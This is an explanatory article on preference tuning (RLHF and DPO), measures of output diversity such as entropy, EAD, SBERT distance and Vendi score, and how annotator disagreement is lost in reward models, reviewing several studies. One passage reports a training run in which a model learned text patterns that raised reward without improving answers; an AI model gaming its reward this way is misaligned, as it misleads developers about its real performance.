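# Preference tuning, the entropy of language model outputs, and annotator disagreement

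## What are preference tuning, entropy and annotator disagreement?

Preference tuning trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers adopted it because a good answer is hard to define in code but fairly easy to recognise. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and here it measures how varied a model's possible answers are. Annotator disagreement occurs when two people compare the same pair of responses and pick different ones.

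### Probabilities, sampling and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I just got a funky phone case!", in which "funky" splits into "fun" and "ky". Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end.

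The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Another example from Xiao and colleagues uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of beginning its response with "I would suggest", then a 60% chance of continuing with "coffee" and a 30% chance of continuing with "tea". The response "I would suggest coffee" has a probability of 6%, and "I would suggest tea" has a probability of 3%. A model therefore has a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible responses to a prompt, and the program draws one of them each time a user requests a response.

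Entropy measures how spread out that distribution is. Each answer y with probability p(y) carries a surprise of −log₂ p(y) bits, and entropy is the average surprise:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Suppose a model only ever answers "coffee" or "tea", and differences in wording don't count. At 50/50, each answer carries one bit of surprise, so the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two answers allow. At 80/20, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. At 99/1, it is about 0.08 bits, because tea carries 6.6 bits of surprise but is too rare to add much to the average. If one answer is certain, the entropy is zero.

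### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to raise the probability of each next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this amounts to pulling the model's distribution towards that of the text. The resulting base model inherits much of the variety of what people write.

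It also makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to executive orders, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences.

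Some of the variety in a base model's outputs is unwanted. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to identify the misconception, but nobody wants it to repeat the misconception in half of its answers. Tuning is partly meant to remove such answers, so a fall in entropy is not by itself a fault.

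The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the base model to imitate example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of the whole sequence. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. For SFT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with responses that hired contractors had written. Lambert reports that responses from stronger models have since largely replaced human-written ones at this stage.

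An example to imitate shows one acceptable response but not what makes it better than the alternatives. So the InstructGPT contractors also ranked the models' responses, between four and nine at a time, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Preference tuning uses these comparisons as training data.

### How comparisons become a reward

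In RLHF, the developer first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that training can maximise. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from the SFT model by replacing its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a score.

The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to rank sports teams from match results. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

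P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the response with the higher reward depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward does not change it. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and rises towards 1 as the difference grows.

The formula can also convert a split among annotators into a reward gap. Dividing the probability that A wins by the probability that B wins gives the odds, which equal exp(r_A − r_B), so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer the coffee answer and 20 prefer the tea answer, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 99/1 split gives ln 99, about 4.6.

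Training finds this gap by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce a quantity called the loss. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's verdict. With 80 verdicts for coffee and 20 for tea, the total loss is smallest when the gap is exactly ln 4. A smaller gap gives the majority verdict too little probability, and a larger one adds more loss on the 20 verdicts for tea than it removes on the 80 for coffee.

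As Lambert presents it, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each item has an underlying strength and that observed choices are a noisy reflection of it. A gap of 1.39 fits a group in which 80 people always choose coffee and 20 always choose tea. It fits equally well a group of 100 people who each choose coffee four times in five, so a single number per response can't distinguish the two groups.

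### The reinforcement learning step and the KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer has the language model generate responses to fresh prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to run freely, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation, and a language model under enough pressure ends up producing text that scores well and reads badly. The standard remedy is a charge for moving away from the reference model, which is the model the process started from, usually the SFT model. Training then maximises

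average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the tuned model's probability for response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. In words: draw responses from the tuned model, note by what factor the tuned model has made each one more or less likely than it was before, and average the logarithms of those factors. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the reference model answers coffee and tea at 50/50 and the tuned model at 80/20, the divergence is 0.28 bits. At 99/1 it is 0.92 bits. (Training code uses natural logarithms, which turn these figures into 0.19 and 0.64.)

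The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A large β holds the tuned model close to the reference, and a small β lets it move further to increase reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used 0.05 for the models they trained themselves. At that value, the penalty for moving from 50/50 to 99/1 is about 0.03 units of reward, which is small compared with a reward gap of 1.39.

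Designers intended the KL penalty to protect variety as well as quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to language models, describes it as an entropy bonus that deters the model "from collapsing to a single mode", and Rafailov and colleagues likewise credit it with maintaining diversity. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) sets out, the penalty splits into two parts, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. One part is the entropy bonus, which rewards the tuned model for spreading its probability widely. The other rewards it for producing text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Only the entropy bonus favours variety in itself. If the reference model strongly favours some answers, the other part pulls the tuned model towards them.

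Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and is hard to get right. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which avoids it. They start from the known result that the best possible tuned model under the objective above multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the tuned and reference models' probabilities for the response. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so the shared term cancels. This gives a loss that the developer can use to train the language model directly on each comparison, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning but has the same target,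 so a theoretical argument about that target applies to both methods.

Lambert describes preference tuning in 2026 as one part of a longer training sequence, which often includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and sometimes a final stage that merges the skills of several specialist models into one. A released assistant has usually gone through this whole sequence, so if its answers vary less than the base model's, that comparison alone cannot show that preference tuning is the cause.

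### Who the annotators are, and what happens to their verdicts

Annotators are mostly paid workers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and selected them with a screening test. They acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large. Companies also collect preferences from ordinary users, for instance by having them choose between two chatbot answers. A growing share of judgments comes from language models instead of people, though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

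Recording an annotator's opinion as preference data loses detail. In many interfaces, annotators compare two responses on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties, and others have an even number of steps, so annotators must choose one response. Lambert notes that even ratings on an eight-point scale commonly end up as only a record of which response won.

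More detail can be lost when several people judge the same pair, because they often disagree (InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time). Suppose four out of five annotators choose coffee. The developer can keep all five verdicts or store only the majority label, "coffee beats tea". With all five, the loss is smallest at a gap of ln 4, as before. The majority label drops the dissenting vote, which no later stage of training can recover, and the data look exactly as they would after a unanimous vote. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice the gap stays finite because developers usually make only one pass through the data and the same network must also score many other pairs.

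If only one person judges each pair, disagreement between annotators appears only as conflicting judgments across similar pairs, not within any single record.

Keeping every annotator's label doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Diverging preferences* are comparisons on which annotators favour different responses, excluding ties and slight preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested whether reward models could distinguish these from comparisons on which annotators agreed. Ordinary reward models, which give each response a single score, did slightly worse than chance even after training on all the annotators' labels. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as a signal among the field's open questions.

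### Two questions

One question is whether preference tuning makes a model's outputs less varied, and if so, at which stage and why. This loss of variety is called *narrowing*. In the extreme case, called *mode collapse*, nearly all probability lands on one response or one kind of response. The other question is what happens to annotators' disagreement when a developer fits a single reward to their preferences, and whether minority views disappear from the tuned model as a result.

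People who care about varied outputs need not care about annotator disagreement, or vice versa. Kirk and colleagues want varied outputs for story writing, scientific research and red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model). None of these uses requires a minority of annotators to disagree with the rest. Xiao and colleagues worry about a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat one. Whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80 matters a good deal to the chain.

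Outputs can narrow even when all the annotators agree. A base model asked for a joke may produce any one of hundreds. If every annotator finds the same joke funniest, the tuned model may tell it nearly every time, and entropy collapses. Annotators can also disagree without outputs narrowing. If they split evenly between coffee and tea, the reward gap is zero, so the reward does not favour either drink, and the tuned model can keep offering each as often as the reference model did.

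Problems arise between these cases, when the majority is small. Xiao and colleagues consider a split of 51 to 49. The reward gap is only 0.04, yet a model that maximises reward with no penalty will always give the majority's answer.

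## How is the variety of a model's outputs measured?

When the only possible answers are coffee and tea, entropy is a natural measure of how varied they are. Real responses can run to hundreds of words, and two samples almost never match exactly, so a researcher has to decide which differences to count, such as those in wording, meaning or the claims made. The common measures count different things, and training can make a model more varied by one measure and less varied by another.

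### Entropy of tokens and of whole responses

Next-token entropy applies the entropy formula to the model's probabilities for the next token, given the text so far. Whole-response entropy applies it to the probabilities of complete responses. By the chain rule of entropy, whole-response entropy is the sum of the average next-token entropies at each position in the response.

Whole-response entropy and average next-token entropy can give very different impressions of a model's variety. If a model always opens with the same ten tokens and then picks coffee or tea with equal probability, its whole-response entropy is 1 bit, but its next-token entropy averages only 0.09 bits because ten of the eleven positions contribute nothing. Entropy also counts every difference in wording, including those that no reader would care about. If a model always recommends coffee but has two equally likely wordings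 at each of ten positions, its whole-response entropy is 10 bits, even though all 1,024 possible responses recommend the same drink.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts entropy into a branching factor, exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole response in natural-log units and N is the number of tokens. The branching factor is the number of equally likely tokens per step that would produce the same entropy. It is 2 for the model that only recommends coffee and about 1.07 for the model with the fixed opening.

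Nobody can compute H exactly for long responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible sequences of ten tokens. Yang and colleagues instead sample 50 responses per prompt, add up the next-token entropies along each one, and average the totals. By the chain rule, this gives an unbiased estimate of H. For long responses they use a substitute that takes less compute, the negative log probability of the tokens drawn. At each step they sample only from the likeliest tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, so their figures describe this truncated distribution, not the model's full one. They also find that the branching factor usually falls as a response goes on, so a model can score lower because it writes longer answers.

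### Measures that compare sampled texts

Calculating entropy requires the model's probabilities, which the developers of closed models often withhold. Other measures need only the model's text. A researcher samples several responses to a prompt and calculates how much they differ.

The simplest measure is the distinct-n score, which is the number of different n-grams in the responses divided by the total number of n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "I would suggest coffee" and "I would suggest tea" contain eight words, five of them different, so they score 0.63 for single words. "I would suggest coffee" and "Coffee sounds good today" score higher, at 0.88, although both recommend coffee.

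Longer texts repeat themselves more, so the plain ratio favours short responses. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this:

EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number, and V is the number of possible n-grams. The denominator is the expected number of different n-grams in T random draws. Researchers usually average the score over n from 1 to 5, but they do not all define V in the same way. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses the size of the model's vocabulary, while *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) raises that size to the power n. Under the second definition, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible pairs, so random draws rarely repeat and the correction for pairs almost disappears. EAD scores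 from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Researchers compare meanings using a network that converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. SBERT distance, named after the Sentence-BERT family of networks, is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. Its accuracy depends on how well the network represents meaning. Shypula, Li and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) that developers mostly train and test these networks on human writing, so they may be less reliable on unusual model outputs.

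An average over pairs also doesn't show how the responses group together. If eight of 16 responses are copies of one text and the other eight are copies of an unrelated text, the SBERT distance is 0.53. It is also 0.53 if all 16 responses differ from one another to the same moderate degree. The Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different responses, is 2 in the first case and 7.7 in the second. To calculate it, researchers arrange the similarities in a table with a row and a column for each response, divide each entry by the number of responses, and take the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. Because researchers often calculate the Vendi score from the same embeddings as SBERT distance, Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement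 between the two is not independent confirmation.

Another measure, NLI diversity, is higher when responses contradict one another. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The score for a pair of responses is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders. NLI diversity is one minus the mean score across all pairs. It is near 0 if the responses all imply one another, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions dominate. "Coffee is the best choice" and "Tea is the best choice" should push it above 1. Developers train these classifiers on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one response with the first sentence of another, the second with the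 second, and so on. As a result, two essays that make the same points in a different order could look unrelated.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) tests how well diversity scores match human ideas of variety, using McDiv, a benchmark of response sets written by crowd workers. For part of the benchmark, a worker wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. On the task where the paper's own measure did best, a threshold on an SBERT score distinguished high-diversity sets from low-diversity ones 90% of the time. That is a good result, but five different ideas contrast starkly with five paraphrases of one. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used model outputs to compare n-gram and embedding scores with ratings from a language model acting as judge. Across 60 conditions, the correlations between these three measures of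 diversity were only 0.55 to 0.67. The n-gram scores came close to their maximum once the judge's rating reached 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising at higher ratings.

### Collision probability and the ratio R

Collision probability is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same. It is the sum of the squared probabilities:

C = Σ p(y)²

If 80% of people answer coffee and 20% answer tea, the sum of the squared shares, C, is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The effective number of choices is 1/C, which is about 1.47 here. When K answers are equally likely, 1/C equals K.

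Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with a target, such as a human population, through the ratio

R = C(model) / C(target)

If the target is the 80/20 population, different models would score as follows.

| Model's coffee/tea split | C | Effective choices | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.44 |
| 80/20 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
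| 50/50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.74 |
| 20/80 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 1.00 |

An R above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than the population does, and an R below 1 means that it is more varied. Skobelev and colleagues call any value above 1 mode collapse, however mild, and find models both above and below 1. R measures only how concentrated the answers are, not which answers they are, so a model that swaps the majority and minority answers gets a perfect score, as the last row of the table shows.

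For survey questions, Skobelev and colleagues estimate the human C as the share of pairs of respondents who chose the same option. Exact matches are too rare in free text for this to work, so there they score the similarity of each pair of responses from 0 to 1, and C becomes the average score. For computer programs, they base the score on the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's.

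### One prompt or many

All these measures take a set of responses and return a number, so the result depends on which responses go into the set. Kirk and colleagues calculate each measure in two ways. If D is a measure and Oᵢ is the set of responses to prompt i, then for N prompts

per-prompt diversity = (1/N) Σ D(Oᵢ)

cross-prompt diversity = D(first response to prompt 1, …, first response to prompt N)

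The study used 500 prompts with 16 responses each. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no per-prompt diversity, but its cross-prompt diversity can still be high because its answers to different prompts, such as a cake recipe and a news summary, may have little in common. Low cross-prompt diversity suggests that a model writes in much the same way whatever the user asks. The choice of prompts also affects cross-prompt diversity, so two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same prompts.

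### When the measures disagree

WritingPrompts is a collection of prompts for short stories. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt from the base version of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, and from Olmo 3 Think, a version trained to reason before it answers. They removed the reasoning before comparing the stories.

| Measure | Base | Think |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 |
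| SBERT distance | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score (maximum 16) | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| NLI diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 |

Think is more than three times as varied as the base model when measured by word counts (EAD), less than half as varied when measured by embeddings, and about as varied when measured by contradictions. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied vocabulary to express much the same content. That is plausible, but EAD pools the n-grams from all the stories, so it also falls when a single story repeats itself. If the base model tends to repeat phrases within a story, some of the rise in EAD reflects less repetition within stories rather than more variety between them.

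Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern as in Olmo when they gave 100 prompts from WritingPrompts to models from the Llama and Tülu families. The preference-tuned versions scored higher than the base models on EAD, but lower on diversity when a language model judged how much the stories overlapped in concept and theme. A claim that tuning makes stories more or less varied is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

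### Temperature and noise

Most systems let the user set a sampling temperature T. Before each draw, the system raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.6, an 80/20 split between two tokens becomes 91/9, so comparing a model sampled at T = 0.6 with the same model sampled at T = 1 would give an R of 1.23. A comparison between two models is therefore misleading if they are sampled at different temperatures.

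Using the same settings for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because settings that suit one may not suit the other. Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1, and then checked how much this mattered. Averaged over 15 tasks, the base model's SBERT distance was 11% lower at their settings than at the recommended ones, and its EAD was 18% lower. This check doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because the recommended settings also cut off more of the unlikely tokens, which works against the higher temperature. On WritingPrompts, the two measures still give opposite results at the recommended settings, where the base model has an EAD of 0.36 and an SBERT distance of 0.59.

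A high temperature also produces nonsense, which is very varied. When Shypula and colleagues asked models for open-ended computer programs, a base model ranked as the most diverse by embedding distance even though very few of its programs ran. They prefer to count only distinct outputs that pass a quality test. Khoriaty and colleagues feed a base model the responses one after another and record how surprising the last one is after the others. Random text would score highest, because nothing helps to predict it, so they multiply the result by a coherence term that is low when the responses are improbable on their own.

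### Less varied than what?

Suppose a base model splits 50/50 between coffee and tea, the SFT model splits 70/30, and the preference-tuned model splits 80/20, as do the people it serves. The preference-tuned model's R is 1.36 against the base model, 1.17 against the SFT model and 1 against the people. Only the comparison with the SFT model, which Kirk and colleagues make, isolates the effect of preference tuning. Neither comparison with an earlier model can show whether the final model is less varied than it should be, because some of the lost variety may have been unwanted.

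A human baseline can answer that, as long as it's clear which humans it represents. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model's answers to survey questions with those of a particular demographic group, and their baseline for programming is a collection of accepted solutions. Human baselines matter even more for claims about society. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues that ordinary scores for model outputs cannot show whether people who share a model end up with more similar ideas than they would have had without it.

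### Spread and the range of viewpoints

Every measure so far describes statistical spread. Karouzos and colleagues distinguish this from what they call representational diversity, meaning outputs that reflect different perspectives. For example, a model could write 16 essays that all favour rent control but use different arguments, examples and vocabulary. These would score higher on most of these measures than 16 nearly identical essays that each set out both sides fairly, even though a reader would find more viewpoints in the second set.

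NLI diversity comes closest to detecting opposing stances, but it doesn't distinguish disagreement from confusion. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that includes contested topics, Think's responses had a low SBERT distance of 0.09 but an NLI score of 1.04, just above the point where contradictions dominate. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the model was expressing a range of stances or being inconsistent. *Beyond One Output* (2026) argues that any single score hides how the lack of variety shows up, and proposes letting people see where a model's responses branch and where they repeat. To find out whether a particular minority's view has survived tuning, a researcher has to label the stance of each response and compare each stance's share with its share in a named population.

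## Do preference-tuned models give less varied outputs?

A preference-tuned model's answers to the same prompt usually vary less than those of the SFT model it started from, and in some experiments the tuned model's answers are nearly identical to one another. The size of the effect depends on the task, and one well-known study found it for summaries but not for general instructions. Many other studies compare a base model with a finished assistant, or a finished assistant with people. They mostly find that the assistant's outputs are less varied too, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from preference tuning.

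### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues designed their study to separate the effects of the training stages. They first used SFT on about 120,000 pairs of Reddit posts and summaries to teach LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise posts. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries and used it in two ways. For RLHF, they tuned the SFT model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, at β = 0.05. For best-of-16 sampling, they left the SFT model unchanged, sampled 16 summaries from it, and kept the one with the highest reward.

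Across 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, the RLHF model's outputs varied much less than the SFT model's in wording (EAD) and in meaning (SBERT distance). NLI diversity barely changed. Kirk and colleagues also ran the experiment on five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored as follows.

| Measure | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 |
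| Per-prompt SBERT distance | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Cross-prompt EAD | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cross-prompt SBERT distance | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A per-prompt EAD of 0.07 is almost as low as the score can go, since sixteen identical copies of a summary with no internal repetition would score about 1/16, or 0.06. The RLHF model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time, although its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's.

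Cross-prompt diversity did fall in other models. In the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, RLHF reduced the SBERT distance between summaries of different posts from 0.73 to 0.63, and LLaMA 7B showed a small drop too. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF biases a model towards a certain style or content whatever the input. In LLaMA, best-of-16 sampling didn't lower cross-prompt diversity on these two measures, so selecting for high reward can't fully explain the drop. The evidence for narrowing across prompts is thin, because the largest OPT model showed none.

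The models with less varied outputs also wrote better summaries. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human judges to compare each model's summaries with reference summaries. The RLHF model won more often than the SFT model, and best-of-16 won more often than either.

The result did not carry over to instruction following, where a model handles requests of all kinds. Kirk and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B models that the AlpacaFarm project had already trained with SFT and RLHF, and initial experiments showed no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models. They suspect that the diversity measures were inadequate, since these work best on texts of about a sentence, and RLHF models write longer responses, which distorts most diversity scores. The SFT model may also have been fairly narrow already, because its training examples came from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003,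 rather than from many people. The most careful early study of RLHF and diversity therefore provides strong evidence about summaries but doesn't establish whether RLHF reduces diversity in chat.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty restores variety. They trained LLaMA summarisation models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Per-prompt diversity fell as β rose, and the summaries generally got worse, even though a larger β should keep the tuned model closer to the more varied SFT model. The training runs probably ended some way from the best possible tuned model, so calculations about that optimum may not accurately predict what a particular run produces.

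### Entropy during and after training

The most direct evidence of narrowing is a record of entropy during preference tuning, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters with PPO at ByteDance, and the entropy of the responses declined continuously during RLHF. The training started from an SFT model, so SFT cannot have caused that decline.

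The reward only partly reflected preference, though. For mathematics and programming, verifiers checked whether the answers were correct, in some cases by running the code. For other tasks, a reward model compared each response with a reference answer. So the decline shows the effect of reinforcement learning with a mixture of rewards. That is close to how developers now train assistants, but it is not a clean test of the effect of human preferences.

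In an early run with six million prompts, test scores rose until about step 3,500 and then fell, as the model learned to produce patterns of text that raised the reward without improving the answers. Entropy therefore seems to have fallen during both the improvement and the decline. Shen and colleagues see the loss of variety as a limit on how far RLHF can go, since a model that always makes the same attempt has little left to learn from.

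An earlier study, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), measured entropy only before and after fine-tuning. It compared base Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which Meta had fine-tuned with both SFT and RLHF. Each model continued the sentence "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" 100 times, for up to 64 tokens. At each token, Mohammadi calculated the entropy of the five most likely options. This averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 bits for the chat model, about a third lower.

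Counting only five tokens probably understates the gap, because a model with a more spread-out distribution has more probability outside its top five. But the figures come from a single prompt, and the chat model was given plain text to continue instead of the kind of user message it was trained to answer. The comparison also covers all of Meta's tuning, so it can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

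Mohammadi also had both models complete "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's completions fell into distinct clusters, while the base model's were scattered. When Mohammadi forced the chat model to depart from one of its usual completions, it still returned to a familiar one. This suggests that the reduced variety doesn't depend on a single choice of token early in the response.

### Tasks that need unpredictable answers

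A low diversity score can reflect a fault or a consistently good answer, and it can be hard to tell which. To avoid this problem, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used tasks where predictability is a disadvantage. It compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 with four tuned models built on each. One was Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct. The other three came from successive stages of the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe, which applies SFT, then DPO, then a further round of reinforcement learning. Comparing the SFT and DPO versions isolates the effect of preference tuning, which comparing the base model with Llama-Instruct does not do.

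When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models chose each number roughly equally often. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models were at least roughly ten times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models. The SFT version was the closest to uniform of the tuned models. People also tend to pick 7, and it was the base models' most common answer too, so tuning appears to have amplified an existing bias.

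West and Potts then asked for ten numbers at once. In a truly random sequence of ten, three repeats is the most common outcome, and the base models matched this. The tuned models most often produced no repeats. Counting how often each number appeared would not have shown that their sequences were less random, because avoiding repeats spreads the numbers evenly. By that measure, some of the 70-billion-parameter tuned models came closer to a uniform distribution than the base model did.

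The models also played two games against an opponent that had access to their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. A perfectly unpredictable player breaks even in rock-paper-scissors and wins six rounds in seven in hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
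|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly unpredictable | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

DPO made the SFT model easier to beat in every case, by about 10 to 13 points in rock-paper-scissors and 32 to 36 in hide-and-seek. This is good evidence that preference tuning itself reduces unpredictability, although SFT had already reduced it even more in hide-and-seek. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern. According to West and Potts, people also commonly grow more confident when a game has gone well.

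In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the tuned models' poems more pleasant. These results don't make base models better general assistants. Among the models West and Potts tested, those that did best on standard benchmarks tended to do worst on these tasks.

### Comparison with people

Researchers who compare a model with people must decide whether its repeated answers represent one person answering many times or many people each answering once. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) measured both kinds of variation. They drew on an experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later chose again. One person's two choices will differ about as much as two people's choices if everyone shares the same vague association, but less if people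 have firm associations of their own.

Murthy and colleagues scored each population on the gap between those two kinds of variation. A model that chose colours at random would score near zero, because its answers would vary as much within each simulated person as between them. The researchers simulated 150 people per model, either by assigning personas with different backgrounds or by other means such as raising the temperature. The human population scored 15.8, and no model reached that score.

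Their other test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word. Among people, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower on both, and models generally showed no more variety for politicians than for animals.

Murthy and colleagues compared five preference-tuned models with counterparts that had not had the same tuning, all with seven billion parameters. Tuning lowered the colour score by 0.5 on average and the probability of more than one concept by 0.08. The pair built on Google's Gemma model was an exception under some conditions. The 0.5 drop is small compared with the human score of 15.8, so these results do not suggest that preference tuning is the main reason models fall short of people.

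Only one of the five tuned models, Llama-Chat, had learned from human preferences, and Murthy and colleagues excluded its counterpart from both tests because it gave so many invalid answers. The remaining pairs involved AI-generated preferences. In some of them, the two models started from the same base model but also differed in their other fine-tuning, so preference tuning was not the only difference.

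*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of requests. It uses 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers, and 1,000 of these prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 assistants at a temperature of 1. To count distinct answers, they trained a classifier to judge whether a user who had seen one response would gain anything from seeing another. A story with the same plot and new character names did not count as different. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs, so the counts are approximate.

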